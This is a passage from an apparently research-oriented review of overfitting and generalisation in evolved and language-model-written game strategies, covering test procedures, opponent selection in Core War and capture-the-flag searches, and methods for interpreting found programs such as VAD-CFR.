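R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible results. With 500 test strategies, the error is below a tenth of this range at least 95% of the time. The number of possible strategies doesn't appear in the formula, so 500 tests are enough whether there are 59,049 strategies or 17 billion. A follow-up paper, *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, calls bounds of this kind "unnecessarily loose" and replaces them with tighter ones that assume average results nearly follow a normal distribution. About 100 test strategies would then give the same precision. All these figures are for a strategy chosen without looking at the test results.

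Chong and colleagues then did 30 evolutionary runs, each with a population of 20 strategies over 300 generations. In each generation, every strategy played 150 rounds against each of the others and against itself, and the better half survived and produced mutated offspring. Mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points instead of the usual 3. The table shows how the top strategy in the population did against all possible strategies, averaged over the 30 runs.

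| Game | Measure | At the start | After 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Opponents beaten | 51.8% | 18.5% |
| Two levels | Points per round | 3.06 | 2.81 |
| Three levels | Opponents beaten | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Three levels | Points per round | 2.87 | 2.85 |

In the two-level game, evolution made the strategies worse. The search could easily have tried all 32 strategies, since each generation produced ten new candidates. Chong and colleagues explain that the populations tended to learn to cooperate, after which their members all scored about the same. Selection then no longer favored strategies that would punish a defector over those that always cooperate. Unconditional cooperators make up an eighth of all two-level strategies, so mutation kept producing them. They are easy to exploit, but few strategies in the cooperative population did so. In the three-level game, unconditional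 cooperators are only about 1% of all strategies, and performance hardly changed.

The percentage of opponents beaten exaggerates the decline, because even tit for tat can't outscore any opponent. Points per round are a fairer measure, and they fell much less, though still by more than the margins of error (0.05 at the start and 0.14 at the end).

An average over all strategies also gives most of the weight to bad players, so Chong and colleagues built a harder test. They drew 10,000 random strategies, let them all play each other, kept the one with the most points, and repeated this until they had 20. For the four-level game they drew a million each time. Each of these test strategies had outscored more opponents than an evolved strategy could have met in training.

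The evolved strategies beat fewer of these opponents than of random ones. In the three-level game, however, they scored more points against test strategies picked from 10,000 than against those picked from 50 or 100, because the stronger test strategies returned cooperation and both sides earned more. In the four-level game, the evolved strategies did poorly on both wins and points.

A single average can hide which opponents a strategy does well against. *The Performance Profile* (2016) proposes reporting results separately for opponents of different strength. In Othello and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players evolved against random opponents did well against mediocre ones, while co-evolved players did better against strong ones.

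A researcher who wants one agent program should test that program alone, because a team of strategies can score higher than any of its members. At the start of the three-level runs, the top strategy could beat 60% of opponents. The top three together could beat 78%, but only if somebody always picked the right one for each opponent. *Relationship Between Generalization and Diversity* (2009) similarly finds that a population of specialists can generalise much better than any of its members.

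Li and colleagues tested their capture-the-flag players against both seen and unseen opponents. ShinkaEvolve, a rival system, scored 0.780 against seen opponents but did much worse against unseen ones. It also lost to OpenEvolve, another rival, in direct matches, although OpenEvolve had lower benchmark scores. With a different language model, OpenEvolve scored 0.452 against seen opponents and 0.262 against unseen ones. Li and colleagues say this drop isn't overfitting because OpenEvolve never learned strong strategies.

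That explanation isn't convincing by itself, since weak players can be overfitted too. The unseen opponents may have been harder to beat. One can check by running the hand-written starting program, which hasn't been through the search, against both groups. If its score falls as much as the found strategy's does against the unseen opponents, the difference is in the opponents.

### A test procedure

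A reasonable test of a found strategy has six steps:

1. Before the search, sort the environments into families that share a structure, and hold out whole families.
2. After the search, rerun the winner in the training environments with new seeds.
3. Change the payoffs and labels in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer.
4. Add control cases, in which a small change reverses the right answer.
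5. Repeat the whole search several times from independent random starts.
6. Choose the final program, then run it once on a private set of environments.

Holding out whole families of environments is a stricter test than holding out individual environments. If versions of Newcomb's problem with different prizes appear in both the training and held-out sets, a program that has learned only Newcomb's problem will pass. This test also requires an agent that can generalise. A lookup table can't, because training on one observation doesn't change the entry for another. If a table passes a held-out environment with a new observation, the untrained entry for that observation happened to start at a good value.

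When the researcher shuffles the action labels, the agent's observations have to include what each label now means, or no program could pass. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten, or adding the same amount to each, shouldn't change what a good program does.

Control cases reveal programs that have learned "one-box whenever there is a predictor". One such case is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and the smaller prize raised from $1,000 to $985,000. One-boxers still average $990,000, but two-boxers now average $995,000. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes here, so philosophical disagreement can't explain a program's failure. Another useful control is the contrary predictor, which fills box B only if it expects two-boxing.

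It is best to score each original case and its control as a pair, and give credit only if the program gets both right. A program that always gives the same answer passes half of the individual cases but none of the pairs.

Repeating the search shows whether the result depends on a lucky start. The researcher should report what share of the runs passed the tests, because picking the run with the best held-out score would again favor lucky runs. A handful of runs is weak evidence. If five out of five succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Thirty out of thirty would raise that lower bound to 90%.

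### How a private set wears out

The 2019 proposal for a contest with public and private environments depends on the private ones staying independent of the search, and they lose that independence as soon as someone uses their scores to improve a program.

Suppose the twin dilemma and the coin-flip box from the two-environment example are the private set. Hill climbing from "always defect" produces a table that passes one of the two. The researcher sees the score, flips the entry for the twin, tests again and gets a perfect score. She now has the right table, but the private score is no longer evidence that her search generalises, because flipping that entry was another step of hill climbing with the private set as a training environment.

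This can happen even if she never sees the private environments. Suppose there are 100 of them and each gives a payoff of 0 or 1, so every test returns one of 101 possible scores. After ten tests there are 101^10 possible sequences of scores, and the program she finally chooses may depend on which sequence she saw. The length bound still holds if 101^10 replaces 2^L. If she tests a finished program once, the private score is at most 0.12 too high, with 95% confidence. After ten tests, the bound on the final program rises to 0.50.

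A private set stays reliable for longer if each test releases less information. If each test reveals only whether the new program beat the previous best, there are just 2^10 possible sequences of results after ten tests, and the bound is 0.22. These bounds are worst cases, and a researcher who mostly ignores the scores will overfit less. But competitors in a contest have every reason to use the scores, and picking the best of many competitors also favours lucky ones. Once a private set is no longer reliable, the organisers can add it to the public environments and write a new one.

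## Changing the search so that strategies carry over

A private test can show that a strategy is overfitted, but the researcher has to change the search to find a better strategy. She can choose other opponents, split the agent into parts, generate more environments, or add noise and penalties. Most of the recent evidence is about the choice of opponents.

### Training against earlier winners

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues first measured how well programs do after training against a single opponent. For each of 294 human-written Core War programs, they had a language model evolve a program over 1,000 iterations to beat it. Together, the evolved programs defeated 89.1% of the human ones and defeated or tied 96.3%. The 96.3% isn't evidence that strategies carried over to new opponents, because every human program was the training opponent in one of the runs. On average, a single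 evolved program defeated or tied only 27.9% of the human programs.

They then changed the opponents. Each of 96 new runs started from one human program. The search evolved a champion to beat it, then a second champion to beat both, and so on, with all the programs fighting in the same memory. After each round, Kumar and colleagues tested the champion one-on-one against 317 human programs. The average share it defeated or tied rose over the rounds, whether champions trained against only the latest predecessor or against up to ten. One champion, which they chose as an example of a strong program, defeated or tied 84.5% of the human programs. On the project's web page, Kumar and colleagues stress that the method achieves this without training directly on a large set of human programs.

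They collected the 317 test programs from two public repositories and call them unseen, but they don't say whether the 96 starting programs are among them. Even if all 96 are, the direct effect is small, because each run trains against only one human program. At most one of its 317 test opponents was therefore already used in training, which could add about 0.3 percentage points to its score. Shared code may matter more. Each round begins with all the earlier champions in the archive, apparently including the human program that started the run. A later champion may therefore contain human code, and some of the test programs may be closely related to that code.

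The later champions had also gone through more editing. A program from the tenth round can build on nine earlier rounds of search, while the programs that averaged 27.9% had only one round and no human code to start from. Kumar and colleagues don't report a long run against one fixed opponent with the same number of edits, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the changing opponents.

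### Forgetting and drifting together

A program that trains only against its latest predecessor can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. The search may then cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of past champions in training from one to ten, cycles fell by 77%.

Longer histories require more simulation. Each battle has two programs when only one predecessor is included, but with the full history the number grows from two in the first round to 11 in the tenth. If every program survives to the end, ten rounds with the full history take about three and a quarter times as much computation. The number of calls to the language model stays the same.

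As the history grows, each new champion also makes up a smaller share of the opposition, from half in round 2 to a tenth in round 10, so later rounds put less new pressure on the search.

Testing strategies against past champions doesn't expose a weakness that none of those champions exploited. In the cooperative populations of Chong and colleagues, for example, few strategies exploited unconditional cooperators, so selection stopped removing the unconditional cooperators. Making one of every ten opponents a constant defector would help. With the usual payoffs and 200 rounds, tit for tat scores 199 against a constant defector and an unconditional cooperator scores nothing, so tit for tat would lead by about 20 points a match on average.

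A history of winners might not include that defector, because it may never have won a round. The researcher should therefore keep some opponents because of what they test, even if those opponents are weak. A few hand-written programs take little compute to run and can stop the whole population from drifting in the same direction.

### Does variety help?

Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites within each round and kept the best program for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. When they instead kept only the single best program overall, fitness fell, especially in later rounds. This shows that variety helped the search beat its training opponents, but it is only indirect evidence about whether variety helps against new opponents.

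Kumar and colleagues also found that the champions of independent runs became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their scores against the human programs, but not in code. They compare this with eyes and wings, which evolved separately in different species, and see it as a tendency towards one general-purpose behaviour. The tendency is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. They estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs also used the same language model, so some of the similarity could come from the model.

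Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested whether using more than one model helps. They ran four linked searches that sent each other their champions. Each search used the champions it received as opponents and could also use them to fill empty cells in the archive. In one version, four different language models wrote the programs, and in another, all four searches used the same model. The baseline was a single search with the same total number of model calls. The table shows the highest percentage of held-out human programs that a champion defeated or tied, averaged over runs.

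| Language model | Single search | Four searches, same model | Four searches, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 70.0 |

The mixed group did best in every row, but mostly by less than the variation between runs. For example, Sonnet's 85.0 has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and the 82.5 beside it has a standard deviation of 10.6. Only the mixed group's lead over four copies of Haiku is clearly larger than this variation. Taking each run's highest score also favours lucky rounds.

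The mixed group had a much clearer lead in variety. Its combined archive filled 80.6% of the behavioural cells, compared with 59.0% for four copies and 63.0% for the single search. But this large increase in variety came with only a modest and uncertain improvement against unfamiliar Core War programs, so there is little reason to expect a larger improvement in a different game.

### Predicting which programs will generalise

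A researcher could also try to identify general programs from their code. Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved program into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, then fitted a linear formula to predict the share of human programs that program would defeat or tie. On test data, the formula explained 46% of the variance (R² = 0.461). A smaller embedding model did almost as well, with an R² of 0.442.

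This is impressive for a game in which changing one instruction can reverse the result. But programs from the same run often share much of their code, so the formula may do well partly because the test programs resemble those used to fit it. A fairer test would fit the formula on some runs and test it on others.

Using such a predictor inside the search would also spoil the final test. The predictor is fitted to results against the 317 human programs, so a search guided by it is indirectly training on them. The researcher would need to fit the predictor on one set of opponents and test the winner against another.

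### Champions, hard opponents and more games

Li and colleagues combined three changes in their capture-the-flag search, FAMOU. Each new champion joins the training opponents. The opponent that the champion beats least often then counts twice as much. The search also replays promising programs to get more reliable scores.

The experiment compared FAMOU with two systems that keep their training opponents fixed. Each system ran three times, for 400 iterations per run, starting from the same four hand-written strategies. The table gives average win rates for the runs that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

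| System | Five training opponents | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

FAMOU's win rate fell by about 13 points on unseen opponents, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 44. All the systems faced the same two groups of opponents, so harder opponents can't explain why one system lost so much more than another. This is good evidence that FAMOU as a whole overfits less.

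Which of the changes helped is much less clear. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Gemini-2.5-Flash. The combined score fell from 0.521 to 0.385 without replays, to 0.450 without past champions and to 0.424 without the extra weight on hard opponents. Without all three it was 0.432, higher than when only replays were removed. Each of these reduced versions ran only once, and three runs of the full system with the same model had a standard deviation of 0.108, so the differences could be mostly luck.

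Doubling the hardest opponent's weight can also make the search focus too narrowly. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest one's share of the fitness rises from 20% to 40%. If the same opponent is still the hardest, its share rises to 80%, and the search is nearly back to training against one program. A third doubling would give it 160% and the others negative weights, so the rule needs a cap.

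FAMOU also used more computing than the other systems, because Li and colleagues gave each system the same number of iterations but not the same simulation time. A full benchmark took about ten hours, and they ran one every 40 iterations. The experiments took over 30,000 language model calls in total.

An evolved strategy later came first in the hardware round-robin and third in simulation at the AAMAS 2026 capture-the-flag competition. This is a useful extra test because other teams also competed, but the results don't show which part of the search made the strategy successful.

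### Separating the general part from the specific part

A different approach is to let part of the agent specialise so that the rest can stay general. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tried this on board and card games in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They are a separate team, based at Google DeepMind.

Their agents use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and spends more time on the moves that look promising. Some of the code is general, such as the rule for choosing which move to explore next. The rest is specific to one game, such as a formula for how good a chess position is. The search evolves the two kinds of code separately:

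1. For each of 50 training games, a separate process evolves game-specific code. It scores this code in combination with PUCT, a standard search rule.
2. Another process evolves the general code and scores it across all the games.
3. When the agents have mastered the current opponent in a game, the best combination so far becomes the new opponent.

To score the general code, they compare it with PUCT while both use the same game-specific code:

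improvement = (score with the new code − score with PUCT) / (best possible score − score with PUCT)

If PUCT scores 0.2, the new code scores 0.6 and the best possible score is 1, the improvement is 0.5, because the new code gains 0.4 of the 0.8 available. General code gets no credit for being paired with a good position formula, since PUCT uses the same formula. Results against an opponent that moves at random don't count, because an agent can beat it with greedy tricks and no planning.

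After five independent evolutionary runs, the researchers ranked the evolved general code against PUCT and 14 other established methods, with 50 milliseconds per move.

| Test games | Number of games | Share in which the evolved code ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65.2% |
| Held-out games designed by people | 19 | 62.2% |
| Synthesised games | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with neural networks as the specific part | 17 | 52.9% |

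The advantage over PUCT was about as large in the held-out games as in the training games, but it nearly disappeared when neural networks supplied the game-specific part. Some of the held-out games also closely resemble training games. Twixt, for example, is a race to connect two sides of a board, and so is Hex, one of the training games.

Only the general code carried over to the held-out games. For each game, a language model wrote new game-specific code from the rules, which all 16 methods shared. The complete agents were still weak compared with specialised programs. Even against these programs' easiest settings, they scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, but 32–41% in Othello.

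Game-specific code can make an agent easier to exploit. In games with hidden cards or dice, part of this code estimates what the opponent holds. Li, Schultz and colleagues measured how much a perfect opponent could win against each agent. Adding the evolved estimator raised this amount from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a small version of poker, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice. The estimator relies on assumptions about how opponents play, and a perfect opponent can take advantage of them.

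They say that evolving everything together would make the code overfit to the quirks of individual games. This is plausible, but their main experiments don't include a search that evolves a single combined program, so we can't tell from them how much the separation contributed.

Training on many games also takes a lot of compute, and running times vary widely. A match of Nim takes less than 50 milliseconds, while an evaluation round of shogi can take up to an hour. If the search used scores as soon as they arrived, it would select programs by their results on the quick games, but if it waited for all 50 games, it would complete up to 95% fewer iterations. It therefore considers a program once it has results from at least 60% of a random sample of the games, and from every broad type of game. A suite of dilemmas would have the same problem if it mixed the five-line Newcomb function with predictors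 that run nested simulations.

For dilemmas, one part of the agent could read the environment and report on it, and the other could choose an action from the report. The difficulty is that the researcher would be choosing the decision theory when she designed the report. In Newcomb's problem, if the report lists the payoff of each action with the contents of the boxes held fixed, a program that picks the largest payoff will take both boxes. If it lists what the agent would earn if its whole program returned each action, the same program will take only one.

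### Generated environments

A researcher can write a generator that produces any number of environments instead of writing each one by hand. An agent may need thousands of them to learn strategies that carry over. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The networks overfitted substantially with fewer than about 4,000 training levels, and even with 16,000 they did better on those levels than on new ones.

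These numbers are for large networks that learn from images. A short program can memorise less, so it may need fewer environments. The general code in the Google DeepMind study carried over to hundreds of synthesised games after training on only 50, but those were 50 distinct games, whereas CoinRun's levels are all variations on one. The studies also measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how many levels are equivalent to one game.

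A generator can easily produce thousands of environments that all reward the same strategy. Suppose the large prize in Newcomb's problem varies between $500,000 and $2 million, the small prize between $500 and $2,000, and the predictor's accuracy between 90% and 99.9%. One-boxing is better every time, so "always one-box" gets a perfect score on any number of these problems.

To make the agent use the numbers, the generator has to produce cases on both sides of the line. With accuracy a, a large prize M and a small prize S, one-boxing earns more on average when

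(2a − 1) × M > S

If accuracy varies evenly from 50% to 100%, and the small prize varies evenly from zero up to the size of the large one, each action is better in half of the problems. "Always one-box" therefore picks the better action only half the time, while a program that applies the formula picks it every time. Extending accuracy down to zero would also include contrary predictors, which are reliably wrong.

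That program still has no strategy for the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has no boxes and no stated accuracy. Adding more box problems wouldn't help, so the researcher has to add dilemmas with a different structure.

Sampling new numbers takes almost no effort, but a person or a language model has to spend time writing new structures, and someone has to check that they work. A language model can write new environments as the agents improve, as in *COvolve*. If the search rewards it only for defeating the agents, it may produce environments that no agent can win. It may also keep reusing a few familiar templates, so that the agents learn the same thing from environments that look different.

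### Noise

In the 2017 prisoner's dilemma tournaments, training with noise helped most of the strategies when moves could go wrong. In a dilemma with a predictor, noise can also test parts of a program that would otherwise never run.

One such part is the entry for an empty box B in the transparent Newcomb problem. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a program that takes only box B when it sees both boxes full will sometimes find B empty. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more than taking only B, so this entry now affects the program's score in the search.

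The reason is weak because the two versions of the program differ by only $10 a run on average, while the predictor's mistakes give the payoff a standard deviation of about $100,000. If each version gets its own random draws, the search would need about 1.6 billion runs of each to detect the difference reliably. If both versions get the same draws, the search needs only one run in which the predictor makes a mistake, which takes about 100 runs on average. Starting some runs with box B empty would take even fewer.

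Too much noise can change which strategy is best. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with 50% accuracy guesses at random, so taking both boxes becomes the better choice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, high error rates can make constant defection the winning strategy. The noise in training should therefore stay within the range the researcher expects the agent to meet.

### Length penalties

Deducting points for length makes it harder for a program to memorise its training environments. The length bound from the previous section suggests how large the penalty should be. For a program of about ten instructions, one extra four-bit instruction raises the possible gap by about 0.017 with 100 training environments, but only 0.004 with 1,540, so the penalty can be smaller when there are more environments.

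A penalty takes almost no computing, and shorter programs often run faster. But too large a penalty removes the reasoning the researcher wanted. In the four-environment suite, "always cooperate" is an expression tree with one part and scores 2. The best rule, which cooperates if the run bit is true and otherwise defects, has four parts and scores 4. With a penalty of more than two thirds of a point per part, "always cooperate" scores higher than the best rule.

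Even a small penalty can create a local optimum, as it did in the harder suite. One way to avoid this is to let programs grow during the search and shorten them afterwards. The researcher deletes one part at a time and keeps each deletion that doesn't lower the training score.

This can delete useful code. If the agent never encounters an empty box B in training, the code for handling one looks unnecessary. The researcher should therefore add rare cases like this to the training environments before she starts deleting code.

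### Stopping early

The longer a search runs, the more it can fit the details of its training environments. The usual remedy is to test the current best program at intervals on a separate validation set and stop the search when its score there no longer improves. This would have helped in the two-level prisoner's dilemma of Chong and colleagues, where evolution made the top strategies worse.

Early stopping could have ended the capture-the-flag search too soon, since several of the sudden jumps came after iteration 300. It is safer to let the search continue, save the best program at each checkpoint, and choose among them at the end. This takes the full search time plus the time for the validation runs. At ten hours per benchmark, ten checkpoints would add about 100 hours to a run like those of Li and colleagues.

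Choosing the best checkpoint also makes the validation set less independent. With 100 validation environments, the 95% limit on how far the score can exceed its true value rises from 0.12 for a single program to 0.16 for the best of ten. The increase is small, but the researcher still needs a private set that was not used to make the choice. If all the validation environments come from the same generator as the training ones, she also risks choosing the checkpoint that has learned the generator best.

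## Working out what a found program does

In *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, lemonhope says that even if a search finds only agents nobody can understand, people could still learn something by experimenting on the agents or somehow asking them questions, as they do with humans.

The worry is serious because the project's aim was insight. lemonhope argues that anyone who designs an agent that passes Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the other dilemmas must have had some insights. That is plausible when a person writes the agent, but a search can produce the same agent without anyone understanding it. Someone then has to study the program to get the insight.

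A program is much easier to experiment on than a human. A researcher can run it a million times from the same starting state and delete any line to see what changes. Most found programs can't answer questions, though, so researchers have to rely almost entirely on experiments.

### Taking a small program apart

Suppose a search on the four-environment suite returns this program, which gets the perfect score of 4:

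```python
def found(run, box):
    odd = run != box
    spare = box and not run
    if run and not run:
        return "C"
    if odd != box:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The researcher can start by recording which lines run and deleting the ones that never do. `run and not run` is always false, so the line below it never runs. The line that sets `spare` runs, but nothing uses the result, so she can delete that too. This is safe here because the agent has only four possible observations, so no rare case can depend on the deleted lines.

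Next she removes one part at a time and scores the program again, which researchers call ablation. If she takes `box` out of the first comparison, so that `odd` is just `run`, the score falls from 4 to 2. It also falls to 2 if she takes `box` out of only the second comparison. If she takes it out of both, the score stays at 4, because the second comparison only undoes the first. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much the program depends on whether there are boxes.

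Ablation can also make an important part look useless. If a program checks the run bit in two places and either check is enough, removing only one changes nothing. Removing parts in pairs would catch both mistakes, but a program with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs, and more than a quadrillion combinations of all sizes.

The third method is to test the program in situations chosen to distinguish between explanations of what it does. The found program has only four possible observations, so she can try them all, and she sees that it cooperates exactly when the run bit is true. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and Grudger play identically against an opponent that always cooperates or one that always defects. They play differently against an opponent that defects once and then cooperates, because tit for tat retaliates once and Grudger never cooperates again.

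A researcher can learn what a program calculates by altering the dilemma. Suppose an agent program faces Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 at stake in box B and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and the program observes these numbers. The researcher raises the small prize step by step and notes when the agent starts taking both boxes.

| What the program does | Small prize at which it starts taking both boxes |
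|---|---|
| Holds the contents of the boxes fixed | Any amount |
| Compares average earnings, using the predictor's accuracy | $980,000 |
| Compares the two prizes and ignores the accuracy | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes whenever there is a predictor | Never |

If she then lowers the accuracy to 90%, the second program switches at $800,000 and the other three don't change.

Finally, she writes a short program from her hypothesis and checks whether it matches the found program. Here it would be `return "C" if run else "D"`, which gives the same answer as the found program on all four observations, so the two are equivalent. When there are too many observations to try, she can compare the programs on a random sample that she didn't use to form the hypothesis. If they agree on all 300 observations in a sample, she can be 95% confident that they differ on at most about 1% of observations drawn the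 same way.

A small difference in a program's choices can greatly change its payoff. Given the same history, a strategy that defects in the first round and then plays tit for tat makes the same choice as tit for tat in 199 of 200 rounds. But against Grudger it scores 203 points, while tit for tat scores 600. The researcher should therefore compare payoffs as well as choices.

### An evolved game solver

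In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (February 2026, revised in May), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied some of these methods to programs far too complicated to check by hand. They used AlphaEvolve to evolve algorithms that look for equilibria in games.

One search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which learns to play games with hidden information, such as poker, by playing against itself. After each iteration, the algorithm calculates each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It adds up each action's regrets and plays the actions in proportion to their totals, treating negative totals as zero. With totals of 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first action 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. Its final strategy is an average of its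 strategies over many iterations.

AlphaEvolve could change how the regrets add up, how the totals become a strategy, and how the algorithm averages its strategies. The search ranked candidates by exploitability, where lower is better:

exploitability = average over players of (payoff from the best reply − current payoff)

Exploitability is the average amount players could gain by switching to their best replies. If one player could gain 0.04 points and the other 0.02, exploitability is 0.03. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The search measured exploitability after 1,000 iterations in each of four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards, and liar's dice with five-sided dice.

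The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR, where VAD stands for "volatility-adaptive discounted". It uses a running average of the size of recent regrets as its measure of volatility, and discounts old regrets more heavily when volatility is high. At the hundredth iteration, it keeps 99.9% of accumulated positive regret if volatility is zero and 99.0% if volatility is at its maximum.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm and tested the resulting versions on the training games and on 14 others. They also tested WOP-CFR, a distilled version, which is a simpler rewrite that keeps only the ideas that seem to matter. The table shows changes in a summary score, where higher is better.

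| Change to the evolved algorithm | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove volatility tracking | −0.842 | −0.029 |
| Replace with the distilled version | −0.802 | +0.119 |

Volatility tracking helped 29 times as much on the training games as on the test games. An ablation on the training games alone would have made it look essential, when it mostly helped on those four games. The distilled version was simpler and did better on new games, which shows that understanding a program can also help improve it. This evidence would be weaker if the test results influenced which parts to keep.

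The large gap may come from how the code printed before the revision tracks volatility. The code seems to keep one running average for the whole game and update it at each decision point in turn. If so, its volatility estimate depends partly on the order in which it visits those points, and that order might happen to suit the training games. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by shuffling the order.

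Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one evolutionary run, so another run might have kept different parts. The training and test games also share families, such as liar's dice, which has five-sided dice in training and six-sided dice in the test. An early trial on slightly different training games produced a different algorithm, AOD-CFR, which performed well without tracking volatility, consistent with the ablation result.

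Some of the numbers in evolved code may also be fitted to the length of the training runs. VAD-CFR doesn't start averaging its strategies until iteration 500, so a run stopped before then has no average to return. Li and colleagues note that the language model generated the number 500 without being given the run length of 1,000 iterations. But the search ranked programs by their results at iteration 1,000, so it could still favour a number that suited this length.

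Another evolved algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, passed a test of this kind. It builds up a list of strategies for each player, and over its first 75 iterations it gradually changes how it mixes them. Li and colleagues ran it on sets of 1,000 randomly generated games with three to five players. The smallest games allowed only 20 iterations, so they ended when the schedule was little more than a quarter complete. SHOR-PSRO still reached lower exploitability than the established methods, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on finishing the schedule. The random payoffs also avoid the problem of shared families.

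These are learning algorithms that solve a game, not agents in a dilemma where somebody copies or predicts them, so the results don't show how a program should act in Newcomb's problem. Measuring each ablation in both training and held-out environments can also be used for such agents. In the four-environment suite, a part that helps only with the training dilemmas would show the same pattern as volatility tracking.

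### Difficult environments and larger programs

How hard a program is to understand depends partly on the environment it evolved in. Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015), in *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, evolved "Markov brains", small networks of logic gates connecting 16 nodes that can each be 0 or 1. At each step, a brain received two bits from either source S, which mostly sent 01, or source N, which mostly sent 10. The brain had up to 100 steps to identify the source, and its fitness was the number of correct answers in 100 trials.

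In the easiest environments, each bit had a 90% chance of taking its source's usual value. Source S sent 01 in 81% of pairs and 10 in only 1%, so a single 01 was almost conclusive. In the hardest, each bit had a 60% chance, and S sent 01 in 36% of pairs and 10 in 16%. A brain that decides after a single 01 or 10 is right only 69% of the time in these environments. If it waits until it has seen four more of one than the other, it is right about 96% of the time, but it needs more machinery to keep count.

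The brains began with 25 to 30 connections. After 10,000 generations, they had about 15 to 20 in the easiest environments and close to 35 in the hardest, where the number still seemed to be rising. Fitness included no penalty for size, but Kvam and colleagues suspect that small brains did well in easy environments because random mutations were less likely to break them.

To work out the strategies, Kvam and colleagues scored each input as +1 if it favoured S, −1 if it favoured N and 0 otherwise, then correlated the inputs with the final answers. In easy environments the answers depended mostly on the last few inputs, and in hard ones on a longer history. These correlations don't fully identify the strategy because, as the researchers point out, almost any strategy would correlate strongly with the last inputs, which trigger the answer. A constructed probe would tell us more. For example,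 after three pairs that favour S and then, just before the brain may answer, one that favours N, a brain that copies its latest input will answer N and one that keeps count will not.

In simulated dilemmas, easy environments tend to produce programs that are simple enough to understand, but they may be simple because the environment rewarded a shortcut. Environments that require an agent to recognise its own program in another agent's code are likely to produce the programs that are hardest to understand.

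### Readable code and unreliable comments

Programs written by language models seem to avoid much of this difficulty. VAD-CFR is ordinary Python, with descriptive names and a comment on nearly every step. These names and comments, which the bits of an evolved ant lack, are a great help in choosing what to remove.

But the search kept or dropped each program according to its score, without checking that the comments were true. In about half of the prompts, Li and colleagues asked the model to explain its change and the expected effect before writing the code. The comments may therefore describe a line's expected effect rather than its actual effect.

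The code printed before the revision contains several misleading comments. One describes a calculation as projecting what the regrets will be after the current update. But the update has already happened when this code runs, so the program counts the latest regret twice. This may well help, since it amounts to guessing that the next regret will resemble the last one.

According to another comment, the program stops totals from falling below −20 to keep them from getting stuck. But the program also cuts every negative total by at least half at each iteration, so a total can reach −20 only if a single regret is larger than 10 points. That can't happen in three-player Kuhn poker, where a player wins at most four chips and loses at most two. In that game, the line that enforces the limit runs at every iteration but never changes a total.

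According to a third comment, one line gives more weight to iterations with large regrets. These iterations do get more weight, but mainly because an exponent changes a few lines earlier. At iteration 500, raising the regret from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 106 through the exponent and by 1.22 through the commented line. It also halves the weight through a line meant to favour stable iterations.

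People's summaries can go wrong in the same way. That version of the paper also includes a shortened listing of VAD-CFR to make it easier to follow. At iteration 100, with no volatility, the full program turns an old total of −10 into about −3.9, whereas the shortened one turns it into −10.01. Running the two side by side would have shown the difference at once, which is why a short program is more useful than a description in words.

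Pepper, in *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research @ IC Workshop*, instead suggests training agents in games where success depends on revealing their internal states to opponents. Open-source games already reward this to some extent, since DupocBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can prove. But an agent that is easy for a proof search to analyse may still be hard for a person to understand.

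### Following a theory or agreeing with it

Even if the researcher fully understands the found program and knows that it cooperates exactly when the run bit is true, they can't conclude that it follows functional decision theory, because evidential decision theory gives the same four answers. The score can't distinguish the two theories either, because the environments are fair.

It seems too generous to say that a program follows a theory if it gives the theory's answer in every possible dilemma, because an enormous lookup table filled in by luck would qualify. No finite set of tests can establish that a program meets this definition, either. For functional decision theory, nobody even has a complete list of correct answers to compare with, because of the gap in the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares concede.

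A better test is to examine how the program reaches its answer. If it follows functional decision theory, some part of it should represent what each action would earn if every copy of the program also chose it. The researcher can overwrite that value and see whether the choice changes as the theory predicts. If it does so in dilemmas that were not used in the search, that result is much better evidence than a list of matching answers.

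Even this can fail to show which decision theory a program follows. The program from the previous section applies a formula to the predictor's accuracy and the two prizes in Newcomb's problem, and both evidential and functional decision theory lead to that formula. Nothing in the program shows whether it treats the accuracy as evidence about box B or as a fact about a model of itself. The theories disagree about the transparent problem, but the program has no input for the box's contents. It seems better to say that the program follows neither theory than that it follows both.

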